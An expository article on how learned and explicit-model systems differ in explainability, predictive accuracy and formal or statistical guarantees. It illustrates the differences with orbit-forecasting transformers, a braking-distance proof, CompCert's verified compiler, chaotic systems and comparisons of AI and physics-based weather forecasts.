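# Explainability, predictability and guarantees in learned and model-based systems

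## The three properties and the two ways of building a system

People want explainability, predictability and guarantees from a computer system that forecasts, classifies or controls something. They want reasons for what it does, they want it to be accurate and unsurprising, and they want some assurance that it will stay within bounds. How much of each they get depends a great deal on which of two main methods engineers used to build the system.

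A *model-based system* is built from an *explicit model*, a description of the system and its surroundings in equations, rules or states that people can read and reason about. Aircraft autopilots and railway signals are traditionally built this way. A *learned system* (also called data-driven) is built from examples. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure changes the parameters in small steps until the function's outputs fit the examples, without anyone writing down the resulting behaviour. Image classifiers and chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way.

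### One task, done both ways

Suppose an astronomer has seen a planet twice, a week apart, and wants its position a week from now. Newton's law of gravitation gives a recipe that fits on one line:

next ≈ 2 × now − before − GM × Δt² × now ÷ d³

Here "now" and "before" are positions measured from the sun, Δt is the time between sightings, d is the planet's present distance from the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Without the sun, the planet would move the same distance again in the same direction, which gives 2 × now − before. The remaining term is the sun's pull, which bends the path inwards and weakens with the square of the distance. To predict further ahead, the astronomer repeats the calculation.

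The alternative is to fit a function to past positions without modelling gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer (the kind of network behind today's chatbots) to predict the next entry.

Those simulated systems were the *training data*, the examples the procedure fits the parameters to. A good fit to them proves little, since a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back other examples as *test data* and score the network on those. The transformer's R² on held-out orbits was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

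A test score is evidence only about cases like the tested ones. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases in a system's training or test data and the cases it later meets. Vafa and colleagues generated orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars, and left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small. A heavy planet passing close to a light one would be a shift, and the transformer's test score of 0.9999 doesn't show how well it would perform there. The recipe above omits the same pull, but an astronomer can see that the term is missing, estimate its size and add it.

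The accurate forecasts might still mean that the transformer had learned something like Newton's law. To find out, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the wrong formulas.

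Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the experimental set-up contributed a lot to this result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which removes the information that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With two positions, a simple linear fit to the network's internal activity recovered the force almost exactly (R² about 0.999). With a hundred, they recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9), but could instead recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse (about 0.998).

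Johannes Kepler fitted ellipses to orbits in the seventeenth century, before Newton. Although the ellipse-fitting network contained less of the mechanism than the one that computes forces, it forecast more accurately on this task because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better on orbits unlike any in its training data.

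### Explaining the world and explaining the system

*Explainability* is how far people can give correct reasons for what a system does, in a form they can follow and reason with. Kepler's forecasting system is about as explainable as a system can be, because anyone who knows school geometry can follow how an ellipse yields a forecast. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, Kepler could not explain why planets move in ellipses. Explaining a system is therefore different from explaining the world. Newton's equation explains both, which is probably why people trained in physics tend to conflate them.

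AlphaFold2, a network from Google's DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and its predictions closely match the shapes that laboratories measure. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Machine Learning: Prediction Without Explanation?*, observe that it does not explain how proteins fold and that its own workings also need an explanation. Boge calls such networks doubly opaque because researchers cannot see how they function or what they have learned from the data. A network's success could therefore rest on a real discovery that nobody recognises. With language models, the complaint is usually that the system itself is hard to understand. According to Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, people generally cannot understand how a language model arrives at its next word.

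An explanation of how a system reaches its output can be correct without explaining the subject itself. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, the correct explanation of its diagnosis is that it relies on the stamp, which explains nothing about pneumonia.

### What predictability and guarantees mean

*Predictive power* is how accurately a system forecasts facts about the world, which the transformer's R² measures. *Behavioural predictability* is how accurately people can foresee what the system itself will do. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 22 has no predictive power, but people in the house can easily predict its behaviour.

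Industry often wants systems that are predictable, like a thermostat. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a respondent from telecom infrastructure described a trustworthy system as one that delivers what people expect of it, "nothing more, nothing less". According to the study, this expectation is in fundamental tension with how generative AI works.

A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a stated property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. For example, Newton's equation implies that a planet's energy per unit of mass, v²/2 − GM/d, never changes, where v is the planet's speed. Since v²/2 cannot be negative, a planet whose energy E is below zero can never get further from the sun than GM/|E|. For the earth, that limit is about twice its present distance. The proof requires no simulation, and the limit holds for all time if Newton's law is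 right and only the sun pulls on the earth. Someone has to state a property before anyone can prove it. Engineers call a precise statement of what a system must or must not do a *specification*.

A *statistical guarantee* is a proved limit on how often a system errs. For example, if a forecaster makes no serious error on 1,000 orbits drawn at random, then with 95% confidence its rate of serious errors on orbits from the same source is below about 0.3%. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when future cases differ from the kind that were sampled.

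### Sifakis on what evidence a system allows

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on the automatic verification of hardware and software. His account of how explanation and guarantees are linked starts in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), which ranks knowledge by how far people can justify it. Mathematics is at the top because a result such as Pythagoras's theorem is always true given the axioms. Scientific knowledge such as Newton's laws generalises from experiments, and a new experiment can overturn it. Empirical knowledge has no theory behind it, and people keep it because it works. Sifakis puts most common sense and most of what machine learning produces in this last category. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) draws a similar line between data-based knowledge and knowledge that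 models can explain.

In a 2019 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, Sifakis concluded that machine learning gives predictability without explainability. He compared Galileo with a network that tells cats from dogs. Galileo applies forces, sees that acceleration grows in proportion, and can state a law. The network is trained on many pictures and learns to separate them, but this produces no law because nobody can say formally how a cat differs from a dog.

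Sifakis's Vienna lecture of November 2023, *AI: Where We Are, Where Are We Going?*, defines a system as explainable if its behaviour fits a model that people can reason about and analyse. For a feed-forward network, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, one can in theory write the output as a function of the inputs by chaining together the functions at each node. In practice the approach does not scale, and researchers can compute approximations only for small networks of simple kinds. A description in plain words does not count as an explanation, since nobody can derive a safety property from it. This standard excludes a lot that a doctor or a loan applicant would accept, but it makes the link between explanation and proof clear, because the same model serves for both.

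*Verification* means reasoning about a model of a system to establish that a property holds in everything the model can do. For example, the controller for two traffic lights at a crossroads might have four states, in which either road has green or amber while the other has red. Checking all four states establishes that the two roads never have green together. *Testing* means running the system and observing what it does. Seeing two greens at once would refute the safety property, but an engineer who watches the crossing for a year without seeing them has not established it. Testing can do that only if the possible inputs are few enough to try them all.

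Verification also has a weakness, because the proof applies only to the model. The model's four states don't include a short circuit that lights both greens, so the proof doesn't rule one out. Sifakis therefore insists that models be faithful, which he thinks is very hard to achieve for a system as exposed to its surroundings as a car.

*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) compares how strong the evidence about six systems can be. Two of them have mathematical models. For the solar system, the hypothesis is Newton's theory, which scientists use to choose what to measure and then test against the measurements. For a flight controller, engineers use a model to choose the tests, and a computer checks the runs for safety violations. Sifakis rates the evidence in both cases as conclusive and objective. "Conclusive" is too strong for Newton's theory, because a model can survive two centuries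 of checks and still be slightly wrong. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts, and physicists needed Einstein's theory to explain the difference.

His next case is the response of a population to a vaccine. Nobody can write down equations for millions of immune systems. Without an explicit model, proof is impossible, but a clinical trial still gives statistical evidence that other teams can reproduce, because statisticians know how to draw a representative sample.

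Sifakis puts question marks against even the statistical evidence for an image classifier. People can judge well enough whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, but nobody knows what a representative sample of all possible pictures would look like. Adversarial examples, which are images that the network misclassifies because of changes too slight for a person to see, also undermine the evidence, because two test cases that ought to count as the same produce different results. Sifakis puts the same question marks against simulated self-driving systems. A computer can check formally whether a simulated car broke a traffic rule, but there is no accepted way to sample driving situations, and ten billion simulated miles are weak evidence until someone shows how a simulated mile relates to a real one.

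ChatGPT comes last, with "no objective evidence". Nobody can specify the correct relation between questions and answers in ordinary language, human judges apply subjective criteria, and there is no measure of how much of the language a set of test questions covers.

That verdict dates from 2023 and doesn't separate tasks people can check from matters of opinion. Whether an answer is tactful or fair remains a matter of opinion, but people also use language models for work they can check, such as arithmetic or a program they can run against tests. Better models don't change which group a task belongs to. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, now concedes part of this, saying that people can validate an answer about a plain fact, such as the capital of a country, without ambiguity, while evaluations of bias or fairness have no objective value.

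Sifakis still holds that testers can refute the behavioural properties of neural networks in general but never prove them, although his Vienna lecture allowed that small networks are partly open to analysis. He also raises a problem for behavioural predictability. According to him, simulations of AI driving systems show that a car that gets through a complicated junction may still fail in a simpler situation, so engineers can't rely on their preferred method of testing the worst case and assuming that the system will handle easier ones.

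Each case below has one of the properties and lacks another.

| Case | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's ellipses | Accurate forecasts, by steps anyone can follow | An explanation of why planets move that way |
| A chaotic system with known equations | An explanation of the world | Accurate forecasts far ahead |
| A black-box weather forecast | Predictive power | An explanation of the system |
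| A thermostat | Behavioural predictability | Predictive power |
| A clearly written program that nobody has verified | Explainability | A formal guarantee |
| A machine-checked proof that few people understand | A formal guarantee | An explanation most people can follow |
| A vaccine trial | A statistical guarantee | A sure forecast for any one patient |

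## How an explicit model gives explanation, prediction and proof, and where it fails

Suppose a self-driving car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, such as a broken-down lorry. It travels at speed v, its brakes take effect after a delay of t seconds, and they then slow it by a metres per second every second. The gap d to the lorry must satisfy

d ≥ vt + v²/2a

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect. Braking then lasts v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, and multiplying these gives the second term. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car covers 10 m during the delay and 25 m while braking, so it needs 35 m to stop. Engineers could program the car to brake as soon as the gap shrinks to 35 m.

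The formula fully explains why the car braked 35 m from the lorry. At that speed, it could not have stopped in a shorter distance. The formula also gives the gap at which the car would have braked at other speeds, about 11 m at 10 m/s and 120 m at 40 m/s. It also predicts that the car will stop after travelling another 35 m, and dividing v by a and adding the delay gives the time this takes, three seconds.

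The proof that the car does not run into the lorry takes a few more lines. During the delay the car covers at most vt. After s seconds of braking it has covered vt + vs − as²/2, which grows until s = v/a, when the car stands still at vt + v²/2a. It never goes further than that, and the lorry is at least that far away, so at worst the car stops with its bumper just touching. The argument holds for every speed, delay and deceleration, whereas a test drive covers one combination. It assumes that the gap was big enough to begin with, so it does not cover a child who steps out 20 m ahead.

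If rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop, but its program still contains the old value, so it brakes 35 m from the lorry. After the delay it has 25 m left, and it hits the lorry at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², which the car can't reach in the rain.

The usual remedy is to prove the property for a range of values. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the computer scientist Edward Lee (2015) writes that engineers must prove that a feedback controller stays stable under reasonable variations in its parameters, as well as at their nominal values. For the car, a gap of 60 m is enough for every deceleration of 4 m/s² or more. The proof then needs only a lower limit on the deceleration a, while an accurate forecast needs its actual value. On a dry road, a car that brakes at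 60 m stops 25 m earlier than the wet-road figure predicts, so the guarantee holds even though the forecast is wrong. The drawback is that the car keeps a gap 25 m longer than necessary on every dry day. If ice cut the deceleration to 1 m/s², a car built to cope with it would have to keep a gap of 210 m.

### Lee's scientific and engineering models

Lee holds that any definite statement about a system, for example that it is stable or safe, is really about a model of the system. He calls this the Kopetz principle, after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who taught it to him. He distinguishes two ways to make the model and the real system match.

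In a 2016 talk, *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, Lee said that when a model and a physical system don't match, a scientist considers the model flawed and an engineer considers the physical system flawed. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's prediction, for example, physicists had to change the theory. In engineering, the model often comes first and serves as the specification. A computer program is a model of this kind because it specifies what the machine should do, and a chip that does something else is faulty.

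Proofs transfer better to things built to fit a model because the manufacturer can correct mismatches. A chip maker can test every chip, throw away the bad ones and revise the design. Lee points out that digital circuits routinely repeat the same logical function billions of times a second for years without an error, despite thermal noise and defects in the crystal. The match is still imperfect because a chip can overheat, or a stray particle can flip a bit in its memory. The deceleration a, however, depends on the road surface, which may be wet. Engineers can't reject or redesign the road, so they can only measure the deceleration and allow for the worst case.

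Whether engineers have to study the delay t or can specify it depends on the processor. Widely used programming languages define what a program computes but not how long it takes, so a proof about the braking program does not establish that the brakes respond within half a second. On an ordinary processor, engineers have to study the timing as they would study the road. Lee describes processors with precisely controllable timing, called PRET machines, which would make the delay part of the specification. He wants engineers to ask whether they can build a system that matches a simple model before they ask whether some model can describe the system they already have.

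### The evidence from CompCert

Software is a good test of how well proofs transfer, since nearly everything in it was built to fit a model. One weak point is the compiler, the program that translates source code, such as C, into instructions for a processor. Engineers could prove a car's braking program correct and still ship a dangerous car if the compiler mistranslated the program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does.

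In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the program's variables. Correct compilers must produce the same checksum for a valid program, so a compiler whose checksum differed from the majority's was probably wrong.

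The hard part was generating programs with only one meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between options. Given code that contains any of these, two correct compilers can produce programs that behave differently. Csmith therefore analysed each program while generating it, discarded unsafe fragments and inserted run-time checks.

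Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six of the silent errors were in its unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified stages. One made −1 compare as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. A PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, so the offset cannot go below −32,768, but CompCert produced one of −44,432. The description left out this limit, so the proof was about a processor without it, just as the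 braking proof was about a dry road. The damage was small because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. CompCert's developers had to take the PowerPC as it was, so their description of it was, in Lee's terms, a scientific model.

Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. These stages rewrite the program to make it faster. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code bugs at all with Csmith, after about six years of processor time.

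This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, because the same test found bugs in every other compiler. However, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover them. CompCert may also have fewer bugs partly because it does less optimisation. Each new optimisation needs its own proof, and *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) reports that CompCert lacks some that many other compilers have.

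In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined later bugs in the compiler and likewise found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands and prints the processor's instructions. One bug, in the routine that copies blocks of memory, silently produced wrong code on four processor families.

They also describe an error in a version of CompCert for the KVX processor. This processor has an instruction for reading memory that returns 0 if the address is invalid. The formal model treated every address outside the program's blocks of memory as invalid. The real processor checks only whole pages of memory, so just beyond a block it may return whatever is stored there. Every proof passed despite this mistake in the model, which the developers later corrected.

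Berard and Kreckel work for Framatome, which uses CompCert to compile protection software for nuclear reactors. The company avoids CompCert's unproved extensions, and a separate program checks the C code against the engineers' diagrams before compilation. Berard and Kreckel have written a proved replacement for the expansion of memory copies, which makes the unproved part of the compiler smaller.

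Proofs on this scale have taken a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that about 32,000 of CompCert's 42,000 lines are its correctness proof and about 6,000 are the compiler itself. For seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, the proofs came to about 165,000 lines, and adding one feature required about a person-year of re-verification.

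Language models are making formal proofs easier to write. Donaldson says their ability to write them improved sharply in late 2025. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. But a checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification, and easier proofs would not have helped the car on the wet road.

### Known equations and short forecasts

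In the braking example, a small error in the measured speed causes only a small error in the prediction. If the car is going 1% faster than its speedometer shows, it stops about 0.6 m beyond the predicted point. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a correct model cannot forecast far ahead.

The best-known example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who wrote three equations for a fluid that circulates because of heat:

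dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 8z/3

Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, and y and z describe temperature differences within it. The equations explain every change in the system, and each starting point has exactly one future. But Faure (2025) writes in *Introduction to Deterministic Chaos with Lorenz Model* that sensitivity to the starting point makes precise long-term prediction impossible, so forecasters can only give probabilities.

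If the initial error is δ₀, the typical error after a time T is roughly

δ(T) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λT)

until it is as large as the system's own swings. The number λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast errors grow. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, rearranging the formula gives the forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

For Lorenz's equations, λ is about 0.9. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting point to within 0.001 and wants to predict x, which swings between roughly −20 and 20, to within 1. The horizon is ln(1,000)/0.9, or about 7.7 units of time. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only another 7.7 units. Extending the original horizon tenfold would require an initial error of about 10⁻³⁰.

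Formal guarantees can hold even when long-range prediction fails. For Lorenz's equations, half the rate of change of x² + y² + (z − 38)² is −10x² − y² − (8/3)z² + (304/3)z. Far from the origin the negative squares outweigh the last term, so x² + y² + (z − 38)² must shrink and the state stays bounded. We can therefore prove limits on where the system will be after a million units of time, even though no realistic measurement is precise enough to forecast its position after fifty.

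Lee gives a case in which better measurement would not help. Two billiard balls of different masses roll towards a third from opposite sides and hit it at exactly the same instant. Newton's laws then allow more than one outcome. If one ball arrives slightly earlier, the outcome is unique but depends on which ball came first, and the two possible outcomes do not converge as the time between the collisions shrinks to zero.

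### Perception and open surroundings

The braking formula takes the gap d as given. A real car has to work out d from camera images and other sensor data, so it must first recognise the lorry. An image of a thousand by a thousand pixels contains three million colour values, and nobody has a formula that turns them into "lorry, 35 m ahead" in every light and from every angle.

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), by Joseph Sifakis and the computer scientist David Harel, argues that systems such as self-driving cars are too complex to model explicitly. Its first reason is that a thermostat or a lift receives simple digital signals, while a car receives huge amounts of noisy data that often fit more than one interpretation. The car has to use these data to build a model of its surroundings, including parts it cannot see, and keep that model up to date while other road users do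 unexpected things.

Their second point concerns the system's surroundings. Traditional safety engineering starts from requirements that people know in advance and deals with hazards one by one. Sifakis and Harel cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and many hazards depend on what people or animals do. Combining parts also multiplies the number of states to check. A controller for one crossroads may have only four states, but ten independent crossroads have 4¹⁰ joint states, about a million, and fifty have about 10³⁰. Some methods check many states at once, but Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change this limit, since even a clever language model does not reduce the number of states.

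Proving each car safe would not guarantee that traffic keeps moving. Sifakis and Harel describe four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop. Each obeys the right-of-way rule by waiting for another, so none ever moves.

They conclude that formally verifying an autonomous system's overall behaviour is not feasible, partly because some of these problems are undecidable once the number of components can vary. That conclusion is a little too strong, since undecidability only rules out a single procedure that works for every such system, and people may still find a proof for a particular one. The argument from perception is harder to answer, because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what the correct output would be.

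Explicit models work better for some driving tasks than for others. According to Sifakis and Harel, engineers can usually formalise short-term goals, such as avoiding a collision or following a set path, and meet them with established control theory. Overtaking and crossing junctions are the hardest tasks, because the car must satisfy strict safety requirements while other road users behave unpredictably. Choosing a route is easier, because a slightly worse route matters little.

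Designers turned to learning mainly for the part they could not write down. They can train a neural network on pictures with the lorries marked instead of defining what a lorry looks like. Sifakis and Harel consider neural networks the best technology available for perception, and propose hybrid designs that keep explicit models for decisions. Lee has since gone further, arguing that certainty and intelligence may be incompatible. Even in a hybrid car, the braking proof depends on the network's output being accurate. If the network reports a gap of 50 m when the lorry is 25 m away, the program correctly calculates from that figure that the car need not brake yet, and the car crashes.

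## Learned systems that predict without explaining

A network can reach a small prediction error without finding the true mechanism, because many functions fit the same data equally well. Suppose engineers had no formula for a car's stopping distance and fitted a function to four test stops:

| Speed v (m/s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance (m) | 0 | 11.25 | 35 | 71.25 |

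With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the braking formula becomes 0.5v + v²/16, which fits all four stops exactly. So does

0.5v + v²/16 − 0.0003 × v(v − 10)(v − 20)(v − 30)

because the extra term is zero at each tested speed. Any other number in place of 0.0003 would work too, so infinitely many functions have no error at all on these data. Between 0 and 30 m/s, the two functions never differ by more than 3 m, which ordinary variation between test stops could hide. At 40 m/s, the first gives 120 m and the second 48 m, so a car that relied on the second would brake 72 m too late.

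More test stops below 30 m/s would do little to prevent this. A network's output at 40 m/s depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to produce some functions rather than others when many fit the data. Neural networks tend towards smooth functions, but the wrong function above is also smooth.

### What the orbit network learned

Vafa and colleagues designed their orbit experiment to measure inductive bias. Their force test yielded five false laws of gravitation. They also made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities, and trained the network a little further on each. A network that based its forecasts on those quantities should produce similar outputs for two planets in nearly the same state. Theirs often produced different outputs for such planets, and it often produced similar outputs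 for planets in very different states.

Their work on the board game Othello suggests that networks instead learn to group positions by which moves are legal. They trained networks on games written as lists of moves, and the top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. When they trained the networks further to output the position of the pieces, many of the boards were wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. Two different positions can allow the same moves, and distinguishing them does not improve the score of a network that is scored only on the next move.

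Networks sometimes learn the mechanism. Liu and colleagues showed that a network that used only two past positions computed something very close to the force. But no one could have told from forecasting scores alone which network had done so.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran a comparable check in biochemistry, in *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-folding Learn the Physics of Protein–Ligand Interactions*. They tested four systems, including AlphaFold3, that predict how a small molecule (a ligand) attaches to a protein. The researchers changed the sequence of the enzyme CDK2 so that glycine, the smallest amino acid, lined the pocket that normally holds the molecule ATP. This removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but all four systems still put ATP there. When bulky phenylalanine filled the pocket, the predictions were still heavily biased towards that site,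 and some had overlapping atoms. The overlaps are stronger evidence than the glycine result, because they are physically impossible, whereas ATP might still bind loosely to the glycine-lined pocket.

### How the two kinds of weather forecast work

Weather forecasting is a good field for comparing learned and physics-based systems, because both forecast the same quantities every day and the outcome is known within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and the learned Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

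Both start from an *analysis*, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere that combines measurements with a recent short forecast. The IFS divides the atmosphere into grid cells and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes. For the west–east wind u, the main equation is roughly

du/dt = −(1/ρ) × dp/dx + fv + friction

where ρ is the density of the air, p its pressure, x the distance eastwards, v the south–north wind and f a factor for the earth's rotation. If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal over 100 km, the first term alone speeds the wind up by about 3 m/s in an hour. A meteorologist can therefore trace a forecast gale back to a pressure difference. The model repeats the calculation for every cell until it reaches the forecast date, which takes hours on a supercomputer. Single clouds and gusts are smaller than a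 grid cell, so the IFS approximates their effects with simplified formulas that scientists partly tune to data.

AIFS contains no equations of motion. Its network predicts the weather six hours ahead from the analysis, then uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. The developers trained the ensemble version first on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2022, and then on more recent analyses. Such systems produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. They still depend on physics, because ECMWF produced ERA5 partly with an older version of the IFS and most learned systems start from a physics-based analysis.

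### Scores in operational use

ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since February 2025, and since July 2025 it has also run an *ensemble* version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather. For most quantities, its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it underestimates their intensity, so its intensity errors are generally larger.

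A Google DeepMind model beat all other computer guidance on both the track and the intensity of hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season, according to an analysis by a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). The model gives forecasters about one more day of accuracy on average, so a three-day forecast is now as good as a two-day forecast used to be (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted it would head to the Florida Panhandle. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told KJZZ that forecasters don't know why such models get a forecast right or wrong (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*,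 2026).

A learned model can score well on average and still rely on a false relationship. In 2025, the first operational version of AIFS forecast rain day after day under cloudless skies at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces it to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain that the network had learned in training. Slides from ECMWF (2026) add that the problem appeared when a new version of the IFS changed the soil moisture in the analysis. The developers retrained the network with a hundredth of the weight on soil moisture, which removed the false rain. The old and new networks had equivalent overall skill, so the usual scores would not have shown which one contained the false link.

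A more realistic mechanism can also fail to improve a model's scores. The second version of AIFS correctly forms the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that such improvements did not lead directly to better scores. The non-ensemble version also smooths the weather less than before, which slightly increased its average error. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that ECMWF accepted the larger error because it considers the less smoothed forecasts more useful.

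Cycle 50r1, the 2026 upgrade of the IFS, caused a distribution shift for AIFS. It improved the treatment of sea ice and the ocean, which altered the analyses from which AIFS starts. Clare and colleagues found that the old AIFS made temperature errors up to 20% larger when it started from the new analyses. The developers therefore trained the second version on five months of prototype data. This helped, but its temperature errors in parts of the Arctic, measured against the analyses, were still 30% larger than the old version's before the upgrade. Chantry and colleagues attribute this to the new temperature profile above snow-covered sea ice, which the network had not fully learned. The ensemble version still generally outperformed the upgraded IFS there when measured against observations.

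### Record-breaking weather

A weather record lies outside the local training data by definition, like the 40 m/s stop in the braking example. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in August 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three leading learned systems with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast of the IFS. They defined a record as a 2020 value beyond the ERA5 extremes from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting neighbouring cells separately.

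The learned systems mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The pattern was the same in 2018. The learned systems underestimated both the number of records and how extreme they were, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. The researchers conclude that the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In a talk about the study, Zhang and colleagues illustrated the problem with neural networks that all fit the same data almost perfectly between −2 and 2 but behave arbitrarily outside that range.

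The comparison has a flaw, however. The three learned systems each give a single forecast, and developers usually train such systems to minimise the squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to arrive in time to hold the temperature to 28°C or too late to stop it reaching 40°C. A forecast of 34°C has a squared error of 36 either way, while a forecast of 40°C has a squared error of 0 or 144, which averages 72. The training therefore favours 34°C, a temperature that will not occur, and if the record is 38°C, the system will never forecast a record in this situation. A single run of a physics-based model gives 28°C or 40°C, so it sometimes forecasts a record, even though the learned system may have had equally good information about the front.

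*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. It tests two learned systems based on DeepMind models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat of 2022. It also includes the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely use it raw. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurred and 0 otherwise.

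| Ensemble | Brier score for heat records three days ahead, compared with the raw IFS | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The correction removed most of the complete misses, which means many of the raw model's failures came from ensembles that were too narrow or too cool. The correction closed only part of the gap in Brier score.

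Wessel and colleagues judged the forecasts against an ECMWF analysis, and the learned systems had been adjusted to analyses of that kind. When the forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned systems' lead over the IFS on records three days ahead shrank to 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for WeatherGen. When they were compared with ERA5, the IFS did better on the same measure. The two reference datasets also differ on which events were records. ERA5 contains 622,799 records for 2022 and the ECMWF analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

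Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism by also selecting cases based on what the models forecast instead of what happened, and HRES still did better. But an average is still not a forecast of a possible day. They also expected ensembles trained on the same history to have similar trouble with records, but newer results for heat are evidence against this. The October study covers one year and one variable, so it does not show whether learned ensembles can match physics-based models on unprecedented storms or rain.

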